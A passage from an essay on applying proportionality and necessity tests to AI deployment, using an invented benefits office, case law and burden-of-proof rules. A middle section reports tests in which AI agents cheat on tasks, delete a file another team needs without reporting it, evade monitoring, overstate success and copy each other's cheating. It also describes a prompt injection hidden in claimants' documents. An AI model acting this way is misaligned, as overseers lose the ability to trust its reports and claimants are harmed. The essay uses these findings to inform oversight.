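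The frontier excludes options that are worse in every way, but it always includes the most effective one, even if that option reveals only slightly more than an evaluation that costs a tenth as much. The article therefore treats two evaluations as equally effective if the difference between them is negligible, so that only the less burdensome one is necessary. It acknowledges that deciding which differences matter can require a normative judgement.

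The AI Office would use this method to spare developers needless testing. To apply it to deployment, a reviewer has to redefine effectiveness as how well a system achieves the deployer's aim, and burden as the expected harm to other people. If the AI Office overrates the most demanding test, the developer pays for testing it didn't need, whereas a deployer that overrates the most capable system gets the system it wanted while other people suffer the avoidable harm. A reviewer should therefore be more suspicious of small claimed advantages in deployment than in testing.

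### A benefits office with four systems

Consider an invented example. A benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year and wants to decide them on time without refusing people who are entitled to money. It has four options:

| System | Claims decided on time | Wrongful refusals a year |
|---|---|---|
| A: an autonomous AI agent | 95% | 400 |
| B: the same model, advising officers who decide | 92% | 150 |
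| C: software that applies fixed rules | 80% | 100 |
| D: a small AI model | 88% | 300 |

The office can drop D because B is faster and makes fewer wrongful refusals. A, B and C all lie on the frontier because none of the three is at least as good as another in every respect.

Under strict equality, only an equally effective alternative can rule out A. No other system decides 95% of claims on time, so the office may use A even though it wrongly refuses 250 more people a year than B.

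Now suppose that an alternative counts as effective enough if it comes within 5 percentage points of the system under review. B is 3 points behind A and does much less harm, so it defeats A. If the tolerance is 15 points, C also counts, and it defeats both A and B because it has the fewest wrongful refusals. The result changes with the tolerance, even though the facts about the four systems stay the same.

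The office can also calculate how many wrongful refusals each step along the frontier adds for the extra claims decided on time. Moving from B to A gets 3,000 more claims decided on time but adds 250 wrongful refusals, or one for every 12 extra timely claims. Moving from C to B gets 12,000 more decided on time and adds only 50 wrongful refusals, or one for every 240.

These rates let people with different values see whether they disagree about the choice. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is worse than 12 late decisions, but not as bad as 240, should choose B. A manager who equates one wrongful refusal with 20 late decisions and a claimants' group that equates it with 200 can therefore agree on B.

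The office should compare each system with the next one along the frontier. If it compared A only with C, it would find 15,000 more timely claims and 300 more wrongful refusals, or one more wrongful refusal for every 50 more timely claims. That looks much better than the one for every 12 between B and C, but only because most of the gain is available from B.

#### Why a fixed floor is better

A tolerance measured from the system under review can produce inconsistent results. Suppose the office sets it at 12 points. When a reviewer examines A, B counts as an alternative and C does not, because C is 15 points behind A. The office switches to B. A year later, another reviewer examines B with the same tolerance, and C now counts because it is 12 points behind B. The office would have to adopt a system that the previous reviewer had considered too slow.

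A fixed floor avoids this. If the office decides that at least 90% of claims must be on time, B qualifies and C doesn't, whichever system is under review. A well-stated aim should already include this level of success.

The result also depends on which options are considered. For example, the office could let the agent approve claims alone but send every proposed refusal to an officer. If most claims succeed, this might be almost as fast as A, with about as few wrongful refusals as B. A might still be slightly faster and so stay on the frontier, but it would be much harder to defend.

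### Who should set the tolerance

The office can learn from research what happens to people whose claims are late and to people it wrongly refuses. Someone who waits two more weeks may have to borrow money for food, and someone who gets nothing may lose their home. But research cannot establish how many late payments are as bad as one lost home. That comparison and the tolerance are both value judgements.

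For a public service, the legislature or a minister who answers to it should set the floor for effectiveness after consulting claimants. The office itself is a poor choice. It knows a lot about claims, but late decisions show up in its statistics straight away, while it may never hear about a wrongful refusal unless the claimant appeals. It therefore has a reason to care too much about speed.

Claimants are well placed to advise because most people who are about to apply don't know whether they will get a late decision or a wrongful refusal, so they have a reason to take both risks seriously. This reasoning applies less to people with complicated claims, who may be much more likely to get a wrongful refusal, so the minister should consult them separately.

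Private deployers raise the same problem. Doctronic's patients could reasonably say how long they would wait for a physician to check a renewal, since they benefit from faster renewals and suffer from the errors. But customers are the wrong people to ask if the harm falls on outsiders. The users of a powerful coding model might refuse any loss of performance, even to protect strangers whose computers the model could help someone attack. A regulator should set the floor in such cases, but could let companies set their own where a system can do only minor harm.

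Whoever sets the floor should do so before seeing the test results. Otherwise, a manager who wants A can argue for a tolerance of 2 points, an opponent of AI can argue for 15, and both can sound reasonable. If a trial later shows that delays hurt people more than expected, the minister can still change the floor, under the same conditions as any other change of aim.

Bilchitz warns that courts will similarly read equal effectiveness strictly when they want to save a measure and loosely when they want to strike it down. The German cases don't quite support this, because the court rejected both the rule about hooves and the ban on puffed rice. His suspicion is more justified for an organisation that chooses the tolerance for its own system.

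### When test scores mislead

The office can make all these comparisons only if it knows how well each system works, but it may have only benchmark scores, which are results on a standard set of test tasks. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a good risk evaluation should be realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous. These criteria are just as useful for judging a test of effectiveness.

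Testing the office's systems on old files would be unrealistic, because those files already contain the documents that an officer once had to chase. New claims arrive with missing payslips and contradictory dates, and an agent that handles complete files perfectly may get stuck on them. The figures for B could also be unrealistic, because officers may check the model's advice carefully when they know they are in a trial, but approve it without reading it in ordinary work, when they have 80 claims to finish by the evening. B's 150 wrongful refusals could then rise towards A's 400.

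A sensitive test can detect differences that matter. If the test claims are too easy, A and D might both score 99%, and the small model would look equally effective even though it fails on harder claims. The test also can't distinguish between the systems if the claims are so hard that every system fails.

A specific test measures how well a model achieves the deployment's aim. A developer might reject a smaller model because it scores ten points lower on a general reasoning test, but that gap may disappear in routine benefit claims, which require little difficult reasoning. A general test can therefore exaggerate the advantage of the most capable model. An easy test is also misleading because it makes a weak alternative look better than it is.

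A rigorous trial needs enough cases. Suppose the office tries A and B on 200 claims each. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 3 points in the share of timely decisions, so the trial couldn't show that A is really faster. It would be even less informative about wrongful refusals, because at the rates in the table the office should expect fewer than one from each system. With 10,000 claims each, it should expect about 40 from A and 15 from B, which is enough to distinguish the two systems.

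A trial of that size is expensive, but the office doesn't have to run one for every option. It can borrow the AI Office's idea of starting with cheap tests. If the small model fails on simple claims with complete files, it will almost certainly fail on real ones, and the office can drop it. If it passes, the office has learned only that a more realistic trial is worth running.

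## Comparing risks and weighing what is left

With 10,000 claims for each system, the benefits office can count how many people A and B wrongly refuse in ordinary work, but some failures are too rare to show up in a trial. Suppose the engineers worry that A, the autonomous agent, could misread a new rule and wrongly stop 20,000 payments at once. They put the chance of this at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 a year. B doesn't have this problem, because its officers would notice the mistake within a morning.

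Multiplying the chance by the 20,000 payments gives between 20 and 400 expected cases a year, on top of A's 400 wrongful refusals. If a wrongly stopped payment is about as bad as a wrongful refusal, A causes 420 to 800 wrongful losses a year, while B still causes 150. The office can rank the two without knowing A's exact total. But if a better model cut A's ordinary refusals to 100, A's total would be between 120 and 500, and the office could not tell which system was safer because B's 150 falls within that range.

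Experience won't soon show how likely a failure is. Even if the true chance is 1 in 50 a year, the office has a 94% chance of getting through three years without one. It would need about 3,000 years without a failure to be 95% confident that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000.

The average also doesn't show when the harm happens. In most years nothing happens, and then 20,000 people lose their money in the same week. An appeals team used to a few hundred cases could not help them in time, so this is arguably worse than the same number of losses spread over decades. On the other hand, everyone notices a failure of that size, and the office may be able to reverse it with one correction, while someone whom A wrongly refuses in an ordinary week may give up.

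AI deployers often don't know whom a restriction will hurt, although courts usually do. A system that is safer in one respect may also be worse in another.

### What tests of AI agents can show

Researchers can now measure some of these risks, at least roughly. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes a test of reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes this case and gives some of the results below.

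| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the first model and the last is too large to be due to chance. A deployer that wants to let Gemini 3.8 Flash work unsupervised should have to explain why it did not pick one of the others. The gaps between the models in the middle are less informative. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the figure for Fable 5.2 is about as uncertain, the test barely distinguishes that model from Gemini 4 Neon.

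The scores don't show how often an agent will cheat at work. The benefits office can't multiply 0.8% by its 100,000 claims a year and expect 800 cheated claims, because the 25 scenarios are not a sample of benefit claims. Rates also differ on other tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found five earlier models cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them and of overstating success in about another 2%.

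Agents can also behave worse in deployment than in testing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An office that lets hundreds of agents read one another's work therefore can't rely on tests of single agents. Researchers at Anthropic add that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and that a bad result matters only if a similar situation could plausibly arise in deployment.

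Somebody also has to decide which runs count as cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more trustworthy, but the count still doesn't measure how much damage each cheat does. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them as negligible and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people probably post the dramatic ones more often. Still, a model that cheats twice as often as another could be safer if its cheating is mostly trivial.

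The tracker gives the benefits office a good reason to drop one model and test the rest on the office's own claims. It does not estimate the chance that A stops 20,000 payments. At most, a high score would be a reason to take the upper end of the engineers' range more seriously.

### Safer in one respect, worse in another

Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates are 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological weapons, and Gemini 4 Neon's are 5.7% and 6.2%. Astra does better on both of these tests and on cheating, so a deployer that cares only about these three tests can choose it without trading one risk against another.

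The models rank differently on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the two most resistant models were Gemini 4 Argon, where attackers succeeded in 2.3% of cases, and Gemini 4 Carbon, where they succeeded in 2.5%. But Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

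Which weakness matters more depends on the job. An agent that tidies a company's internal files reads little that strangers have written, so cheating is the bigger worry. The benefits office's agent reads letters and payslips from anyone who applies, and a fraudster could hide text in one of them instructing the agent to approve the claim. The office could also change the job, for example by having a separate model extract the figures from each document and giving the agent only those figures.

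Sometimes both weaknesses remain and lead to different kinds of harm. Suppose one model causes 50 fewer wrongful refusals a year than another but leaks ten more claimants' files. The office only has to decide whether one leak is worse than five wrongful refusals, not exactly how bad a leak is. Claimants could help it decide.

### Small effects on many people

Ed Bridges, whose case against South Wales Police succeeded because the force's rules were too vague, also argued that its use of facial recognition was disproportionate. The police had scanned crowds in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. His lawyers argued that the lower court had weighed the benefits to the public against the effect on Bridges alone, when it should have counted the effect on everyone who walked past the cameras. They did not claim that a less intrusive measure would have worked.

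In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal said that the effect on each passer-by was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and that a negligible effect does not carry more weight just because other people experience it too. "It is not a question of simple multiplication," the judges wrote. They didn't need to decide this point, since Bridges had already won.

Menéndez González and Syrrakos (2024), in *Preserving Public Values in The Automated State*, argue that a focus on individuals suits AI badly because its effects grow with scale and may fall hardest on groups such as refugees. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed live facial recognition cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). British law does consider the number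 of people affected in other areas. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, note that it gives intelligence agencies' bulk datasets special treatment because most of the people in them are of no interest to the agencies.

The best legal defence of the ruling is that Bridges complained about two particular days and about the effect on himself. The judges accepted that when someone challenges a general measure, such as a policy or statute, it may well be right to consider everyone it affects. The ruling is therefore narrower than its best-known sentence suggests.

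Refusing to add up tiny harms also has a moral defence. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician suffering painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Stopping the shocks means interrupting the broadcast for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the station must do it however many people are watching, because no number of small annoyances can justify leaving someone in agony. A court that added up tiny harms would also have to add up tiny benefits. The police could then weigh the slight reassurance of 470,000 shoppers against the rights of one man they had arrested by mistake.

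I find this persuasive for trifles, but the critics have a reply that needs no adding up.

 

If police can recognise anyone in any street, people may stay away from protests or places of worship, and that is a loss to public life even if each scan is harmless. A court could take this loss into account when judging a general policy. The High Court considered such a policy in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), but the challenge was about whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough, and the police won. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, thinks this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

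AI deployers should not apply the sentence about multiplication to cases in which each person faces a small *chance* of serious harm. In those cases, multiplying that chance by the number of people is the right way to count the expected harms. If A's rare failure could hit any claimant, each one has a yearly chance of between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 250 of wrongly losing a payment. With 100,000 claimants, even the lower figure means 20 expected losses a year, each a serious harm to a real person.

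### Alexy's weight formula

For the balancing step, Alexy's first law is that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He later turned this into a formula:

Relative weight = (G₁ × I₁ × R₁) ÷ (G₂ × I₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the right that the measure interferes with, and the bottom line describes its aim.

- G is the general importance of each principle, apart from the case at hand. The two are often equal and cancel out.
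- I₁ is how seriously the measure harms the right, and I₂ is how seriously the aim would suffer without the measure. Light counts as 1, moderate as 2 and serious as 4.
- R is how reliable the evidence is for each of those judgements. Reliable counts as 1, plausible as ½ and "not evidently false" as ¼.

If the result is above 1, the right takes priority over the measure. If it is below 1, the measure may stand. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, so the legislature may choose. Alexy's easy case, the tobacco warnings, gives a result of 1 ÷ 4, so the warnings may stand.

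The formula reproduces his second law, that the more serious an interference is, the more certain its underlying premises must be. Suppose a law interferes seriously with a right to prevent a serious harm. With reliable evidence on both sides, the result is 4 ÷ 4, a stalemate. If the evidence that the law is needed is only plausible, the result rises to 4 ÷ 2 and the law fails. On the same evidence, a light interference for the same purpose would give 1 ÷ 2 and pass.

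#### The formula in the benefits office

A manager could use the formula to ask whether A's extra speed over B justifies its extra harm. A decides 3,000 more claims on time. If the manager rates this as a moderate benefit with reliable evidence, the bottom line of the formula is 2. A also adds 250 ordinary refusals and 20 to 400 expected losses from the rare failure, for a total of 270 to 650.

| Chance of the rare failure | Extra wrongful losses a year | Harm | Evidence | Result |
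|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 270 | Moderate (2) | Reliable (1), as most come from the trial | 1 |
| 1 in 50 | 650 | Serious (4) | Plausible (½) | 1 |
| 1 in 50 | 650 | Serious (4) | Not evidently false (¼) | ½ |

The expected harm more than doubles from the first row to the second, but the result stays the same because weaker evidence offsets the increase. In the third row the evidence is weaker still, and A passes. An office that never investigated the fault would therefore find A easier to justify than one that had.

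This happens because Alexy designed the formula for a state that restricts a right. The restriction is usually certain, and the doubt concerns the need for it, so doubt counts against the state. With a risky AI system, much of the doubt concerns the harm. The second law suggests that anyone who defends A should need strong evidence that the failure is very unlikely, because the possible harm is serious. Doubt would then count against A. Without some limit, though, anybody could block a system by imagining a disaster, so the critic should at least be able to describe how the failure would happen, as the engineers can.

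The grades also look more precise than they are. The manager chose to call 270 losses moderate and 650 serious. If 3,000 late decisions counted as a light harm instead of a moderate one, every result in the table would double. A failure that stopped two million payments would score 4, the same as one that stopped 20,000. Alexy allows for finer scales, but a finer scale doesn't help someone who has no basis for choosing a grade. He also uses the numbers to show the structure of an argument, and each grade still needs reasons. Those reasons can reflect the reviewer's politics. Janjeva and colleagues cite an experiment in which legal experts' policy preferences appeared to affect whether they judged an action proportionate.

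A break-even figure is more useful than a score. The improved version of A makes only 100 ordinary refusals, 50 fewer than B. The rare failure cancels that advantage if its yearly chance is 1 in 400, because 20,000 ÷ 400 = 50. The engineers then have to judge only whether the chance is above or below that figure. If they can't, the office should say so instead of hiding the problem in a grade.

### Can anyone compare these goods?

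Stavros Tsakyrakis, in *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* (2009), objects to balancing itself because it assumes that a single scale can measure every right and public interest, and no such scale exists. He argues that talk of weights makes a moral choice look like a neutral measurement, which lets judges avoid giving the moral argument. The American judge Antonin Scalia made a similar complaint in 1988, when he compared one such balancing exercise to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

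In *Proportionality*, Möller (2012) replies that critics often confuse one author's theory, or one court's bad decision, with the principle itself. Nobody would abandon the concept of justice because Robert Nozick's theory of it was unconvincing. To defeat proportionality, a critic would have to construct its strongest version and show that even that fails.

The reply works well against an attack on the weight formula. A reviewer can drop Alexy's numbers and still ask whether speed is a good enough reason to leave more people without money. Janjeva and colleagues also think that people can give considerations more or less weight without exact values. The office has to make this comparison whether or not it believes that timely decisions and wrongful refusals share a scale, because choosing A over B means accepting one more wrongful refusal for every 12 extra timely decisions, even before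 counting the rare failure.

Tsakyrakis still has a point that some harms should not be traded at all. Suppose A were fast because it refused everyone with a foreign-sounding name. No number of timely decisions would make that acceptable, and a reviewer would be wrong even to enter it in the formula as a "serious" interference that a large enough benefit could outweigh. The office should rule out such options before it weighs anything.

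### Risks that move to other people

A safer option can move a risk instead of removing it. The office might staff B by moving officers from disability claims, which would then take longer. The office's comparison would include B's low number of wrongful refusals but not the longer waits for disability claims. Similarly, if Doctronic took a dangerous drug off its list, some patients would see a doctor, but others might go without or buy the drug from an unlicensed website.

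Harm can also spread through other organisations. Janjeva and colleagues argue that a proper assessment of an automated method must consider what others will do with its results, and they want agencies to track the combined effect of systems that feed into one another. If a housing authority's software stops rent support whenever the benefits office refuses a claim, a wrongful refusal may cost someone their home. A's 250 extra refusals would then do much more harm than is apparent from the benefits office's own records.

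If a restriction would push harm elsewhere, the reviewer should count that harm in full. But companies can abuse this rule, since any of them can say that a restriction would send its customers to a more dangerous competitor. That claim needs evidence, such as what customers did the last time the service was down or a rival withdrew a similar feature.

Who bears the risk also matters. Moving risk from customers who chose a service to strangers who get nothing from it is a poor trade, even if the total risk falls slightly. On Hansson's view, those strangers could fairly ask what they receive in return.

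### The harm of not deploying

Refusing to deploy a system can hurt people too. Janjeva and colleagues write that in national security, the acceptable intrusion on bystanders depends on what could happen if investigators miss the person they are looking for. A technique that wrongly flags many people might be justified when an attack is imminent, but not in a long investigation with no deadline. They also report that analysts generally consider a missed threat the most serious mistake and accept more false alarms under pressure. That is understandable, but an analyst who will be blamed for a missed attack, and not for intruding on a stranger, has a reason to overestimate the harm of holding back.

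People also exaggerate this harm by comparing the system with nothing. Rejecting A would make 3,000 more decisions late, because A would decide 95,000 claims on time and B would decide 92,000. A's supporters might ignore B and say that 95,000 people would not get a timely decision. Comparing a system with having no AI helps answer a different question, whether the office should use B at all. Suppose that before the office had any AI, its officers decided 70% of claims on time and wrongly refused 140 people a year. Giving up B would then spare ten people a wrongful refusal but make 22,000 others wait, which would be very hard to defend.

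Rejection doesn't have to be permanent, either. If the engineers expect to understand A's fault within a year, the office can use B until then and decide again. The net harm from waiting is that year's 3,000 late decisions, minus whatever harm A would have done.

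## Proving the case and having it reviewed

The benefits office's own engineers have warned it that A could stop 20,000 payments at once. A claimants' group has never seen the software and would struggle to discover the fault. If the group had to prove that A was dangerous, the office could win by not disclosing the warning. The result of a necessity test can therefore depend on who has to prove what, and on whether anyone outside the organisation checks the answer.

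### Three ways to divide the burden of proof

A burden of proof settles who has to produce evidence and who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Under the strictest arrangement, the decision-maker must rule out every alternative, as the Strasbourg formula in *Nada* seems to require. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence, but nobody could ever meet it, because even if the office tested 50 systems, a critic could still ask about another.

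A court can instead require the challenger to name an alternative, and perhaps to prove that it works. *Procedural Rationality* (Popelier and Van De Heyning, 2013) describes Belgian gambling cases in which the constitutional court expected the applicant to provide evidence of other measures. When Spain's constitutional court reviews criminal laws, it counts an alternative only if it is obviously less intrusive and "manifestly equivalent" to the law. Such requirements protect an elected legislature from speculative challenges, but they would reward a company for withholding information.

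Under the third arrangement, which international trade law uses, the burden moves from one side to the other during the case.

### Online betting and old tyres

The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) let a country restrict trade if this is "necessary" for certain aims, such as protecting public morals or health. When another country complains, the argument runs as follows:

1. The country defending its measure presents evidence on how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. It does not have to discuss alternatives yet.
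2. The complaining country may propose an alternative that complies with WTO rules.
3. The defending country must then show that the alternative is not "reasonably available", for example because it costs far too much or would not give the level of protection the country has chosen. If it succeeds, the measure counts as necessary.

The WTO's Appellate Body set out these steps in *US–Gambling* (2005), after Antigua and Barbuda complained about American laws against online betting. A lower panel had found the laws unnecessary because the United States had refused to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed this finding because negotiations have an uncertain result and so can't be compared with a ban. It also held that a country need not list every possible alternative and disprove each one, which it called an "often impossible burden". Antigua had named no other suitable alternative,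 so the United States won on necessity, but it lost on a different point because American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

People who challenge an AI deployment can avoid Antigua's mistake by naming a specific alternative, such as keeping physician approval for Doctronic's first 10,000 renewals. Saying that Doctronic should have done more research does not describe an alternative, because nobody knows what the research would have found.

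The second case, *Brazil–Tyres* (2007), concerned a ban on importing retreaded tyres, which are worn tyres with a new outer layer. Brazil wanted fewer waste tyres because mosquitoes breed in them and piles of them catch fire. The European Communities suggested landfills, stockpiles, incinerators and recycling instead. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted Brazil's objections to all four. Landfills can leak toxic substances, incinerators can emit them, stockpiles can burn, and recycling was too expensive to deal with many tyres. The judges did not see how a comparison could be meaningful if it ignored the risks of the alternative.

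The European Communities also suggested that Brazil enforce its existing tyre rules better. The Appellate Body answered that those rules were already part of Brazil's strategy and complemented the ban, so they could not replace it. The argument is reasonable for tyres, but an AI company could abuse it by replying that it already has filters when a critic asks for better ones.

WTO law also lets the defending country choose its own level of protection. Brazil had chosen to reduce the risks "to the maximum extent possible", a level almost no milder measure could match. A government protecting its population from malaria may be entitled to make that choice. When a company is defending its decision, the reviewer should insist on a fixed minimum level of protection.

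### A moving burden for AI

With some changes, the WTO model suits AI better than the other two, because under it the developer has a finite amount of work to do and outsiders don't have to prove things they cannot know. But both sides in a trade dispute are governments with lawyers and experts, and even Antigua complained that it had no proper chance to answer the American defence. Patients and benefit claimants are much less able than a government to answer a developer's defence.

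The company should have to cover the obvious alternatives in its opening case, including those that similar organisations already use. A challenger who wants to add another should only have to describe it concretely and give some reason to think it would work. The company must then answer with test results, staffing figures or other relevant evidence. If it refuses to show the reviewer relevant data, the reviewer should assume that the data supports the challenger.

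When the evidence is evenly balanced, the company should lose if the system could seriously injure people, because it is proposing to expose them to that danger. If the system could do only minor harm, the challenger should lose, because otherwise a few doubts could block a useful product.

A reviewer can group similar proposals, reject vague ones and read confidential data in private. These powers address the objection companies will raise, that rivals and campaigners could overwhelm them with proposals and use the procedure to extract trade secrets. The procedure still burdens the company, but much less than trying to rule out every alternative in advance would.

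### What a usable record contains

A company can answer a challenge quickly only if it wrote down its reasons at the time. Bunnings had not, and lost on that point even though the Tribunal accepted its choice. Suppose the benefits office decides to use B, the model that advises officers. Its record might look like this, with invented details:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Decide at least 90% of claims on time while refusing as few entitled people as possible |
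| Dates | Minister fixed the 90% floor on 2 March; trials began on 1 April; office chose B on 20 August |
| Options considered | A, B, C and D, plus a proposal from a claimants' group that the agent approve claims alone and officers check every refusal |
| Evidence | Trials of A and B on 10,000 ordinary claims each; C's results from last year; a smaller trial of D; no trial yet of the claimants' proposal |
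| Reasons for rejection | A: 250 more wrongful refusals a year than B, and a fault that could stop 20,000 payments. C: 80% on time. D: 88% on time |
| Conditions for reopening | Results from the claimants' proposal, due in January; more than 200 wrongful refusals a year under B; a new version of the model; otherwise 12 months |

The dates show that nobody adjusted the floor to suit the results. The entry on the claimants' proposal records a gap and a date for closing it, which is more useful to a reviewer than a confident guess. The limit of 200 wrongful refusals would help show whether officers still check the model's advice after the trial.

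For each piece of evidence, the office should record what it compared. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that during the facial recognition pilot in Croydon, overall crime there fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. That is some evidence that the cameras helped, but crime may have fallen for other reasons. The figure also doesn't show what the police could have achieved by spending the same money on more officers. Figures from a similar area without cameras would help show whether the cameras caused the fall, and a trial with extra officers would help show what that alternative could achieve.

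The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) by IPCO's TAP, the technology panel that advises Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, has good questions for filling in such a record. It asks whether the system is a minor improvement or a step change in scale, why a rules-based approach would not be suitable, what false alarms and missed cases lead to, and who may change the settings. It also asks how often someone will retest the model and who is responsible for checking that this happens. The panel stresses that its aid is neither the legal test nor the Commissioner's policy. The question that compares AI with "any other automated approach" needs widening, because an agency could answer it fully without considering an officer who does the work by hand.

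### Do written assessments change decisions?

An organisation can fill in all six rows of the table after it has already decided. It is hard to say how often this happens. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) reports that earlier studies of these assessments often contradict each other, and that few observations date from after the GDPR took effect. Many of the studies are also small or narrow. One study of smart cities in Belgium used interviews and a survey, each with fewer than 20 data protection experts. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (2024), a review of this literature, includes accounts of practice at Siemens and Vodafone that both date from 2012.

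Benefit-cost analysis, an older kind of assessment, provides better evidence. Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley, in *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (2007), examined 74 analyses that the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote for its own regulations between 1982 and 1999. Under three presidents, a significant share of these gave no basic information on policy alternatives. An expert agency wrote them for expensive rules, so there is little reason to expect more from a company that assesses its own chatbot.

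Publication requirements can fail too. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. An AI law that requires companies to search for alternatives should therefore also require any company that thinks it is exempt to say so publicly and explain why.

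Germany's coronavirus contact-tracing app is a more encouraging case, though only in part. *Analysis and Constructive Criticism of the Official Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) faults the first official assessment for concentrating on the app instead of the whole system around it. Later versions improved after outside experts criticised it and wrote their own. But the official assessment appeared in June 2020, just before the app's release. The government had already made the most important choice in April, when public criticism persuaded it to adopt a less intrusive design that kept records of people's contacts on their phones and not on a central server.

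Even an honest assessment depends on the standards the organisation picks. In *Fairness and Data Protection Impact Assessments*, Kasirzadeh and Clifford (2021) found that regulators' guidance rarely mentions fairness, and they point to organisations' key role in deciding what is fair. The benefits office could similarly make its record look excellent by counting only the wrongful refusals that claimants appeal against.

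These findings suggest that a company should publish its aim and its list of options while it can still change course, and that someone who doesn't work for the company should read both. They don't show that written assessments are useless.

### How courts review technical judgements

A judge who reviews the benefits office's choice may know nothing about language models. Courts usually defer to decision-makers to some extent in such cases. Popelier and Van De Heyning suggest that Belgium's constitutional court defers partly because comparing alternatives means predicting the effects of untried measures, often without enough data. Germany's constitutional court let the authorities choose how to limit aircraft noise and did not examine whether a milder measure was available.

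Under EU law, courts often will not intervene in an authority's complex technical or economic assessment unless the authority made a "manifest error". The EU's General Court explained in *AIUFFASS* (1996) that the challenger must produce evidence that makes the authority's assessment of the facts implausible. Suppose the office says that B decides 92% of claims on time. An expert who gets 91% with another statistical method has not shown a manifest error, but one who shows that the trial left out every claim with a missing document probably has, because so many ordinary claims are missing a document.

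This review would be very weak if judges looked only for obvious mistakes in the conclusion. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a dispute over a merger of packaging companies, the EU's Court of Justice said that judges must also check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusion. A judge can do much of this checking without deciding which model is best.

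A 1991 customs case shows how a court can review a technical decision without settling the technical question itself. The Technical University of Munich had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if no manufacturer in the European Community made an instrument of equivalent scientific value. The European Commission consulted a group of experts, concluded that a Dutch microscope was equivalent, and refused the exemption. The Court of Justice found the decision invalid without having to compare the two microscopes. The experts lacked the necessary knowledge of chemistry, biology and geography, the university had not had a chance to put its case to them, and the Commission had not given adequate reasons.

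A reviewer could handle a dispute about two AI models the same way, by asking who judged them equivalent, whether those people understood the work, and whether they heard from its users. This partly avoids Lavrysen's dilemma about procedural review, because the reviewer does more than look for signs of effort but still leaves the technical choice to others.

A duty to consider alternatives doesn't guarantee a good choice. American federal agencies have to study the environmental effects of major projects and consider alternatives. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a planned ski resort, the US Supreme Court said that the law requiring these studies prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". In 2025 the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies even on how detailed the studies need to be.

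Popelier and Van De Heyning argue that judges defer to a legislature because they assume it has expertise and has held an informed debate. They defend procedural review because it lets judges check that assumption against the record. The same argument applies to companies. A developer that asks for deference because it understands its model should have to show that it studied the question. Developers have no special expertise in value judgements, so a reviewer has no reason to defer to them on those.

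### Who should review the record

An internal board can act fastest and see everything, including the engineers' doubts about A. That makes it well suited to writing the record, but because it works for the organisation that wants to deploy the system, it is a poor choice to make the final decision.

A court is independent and can order the company to hand over documents, but it usually acts after the harm, and only if somebody can afford to sue. A regulator can act earlier, compare companies with one another and build up technical staff. But if the European data protection cases are a guide, it may still act years after deployment unless the law makes the company wait for its review.

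#### Making AI unlawful until someone justifies it

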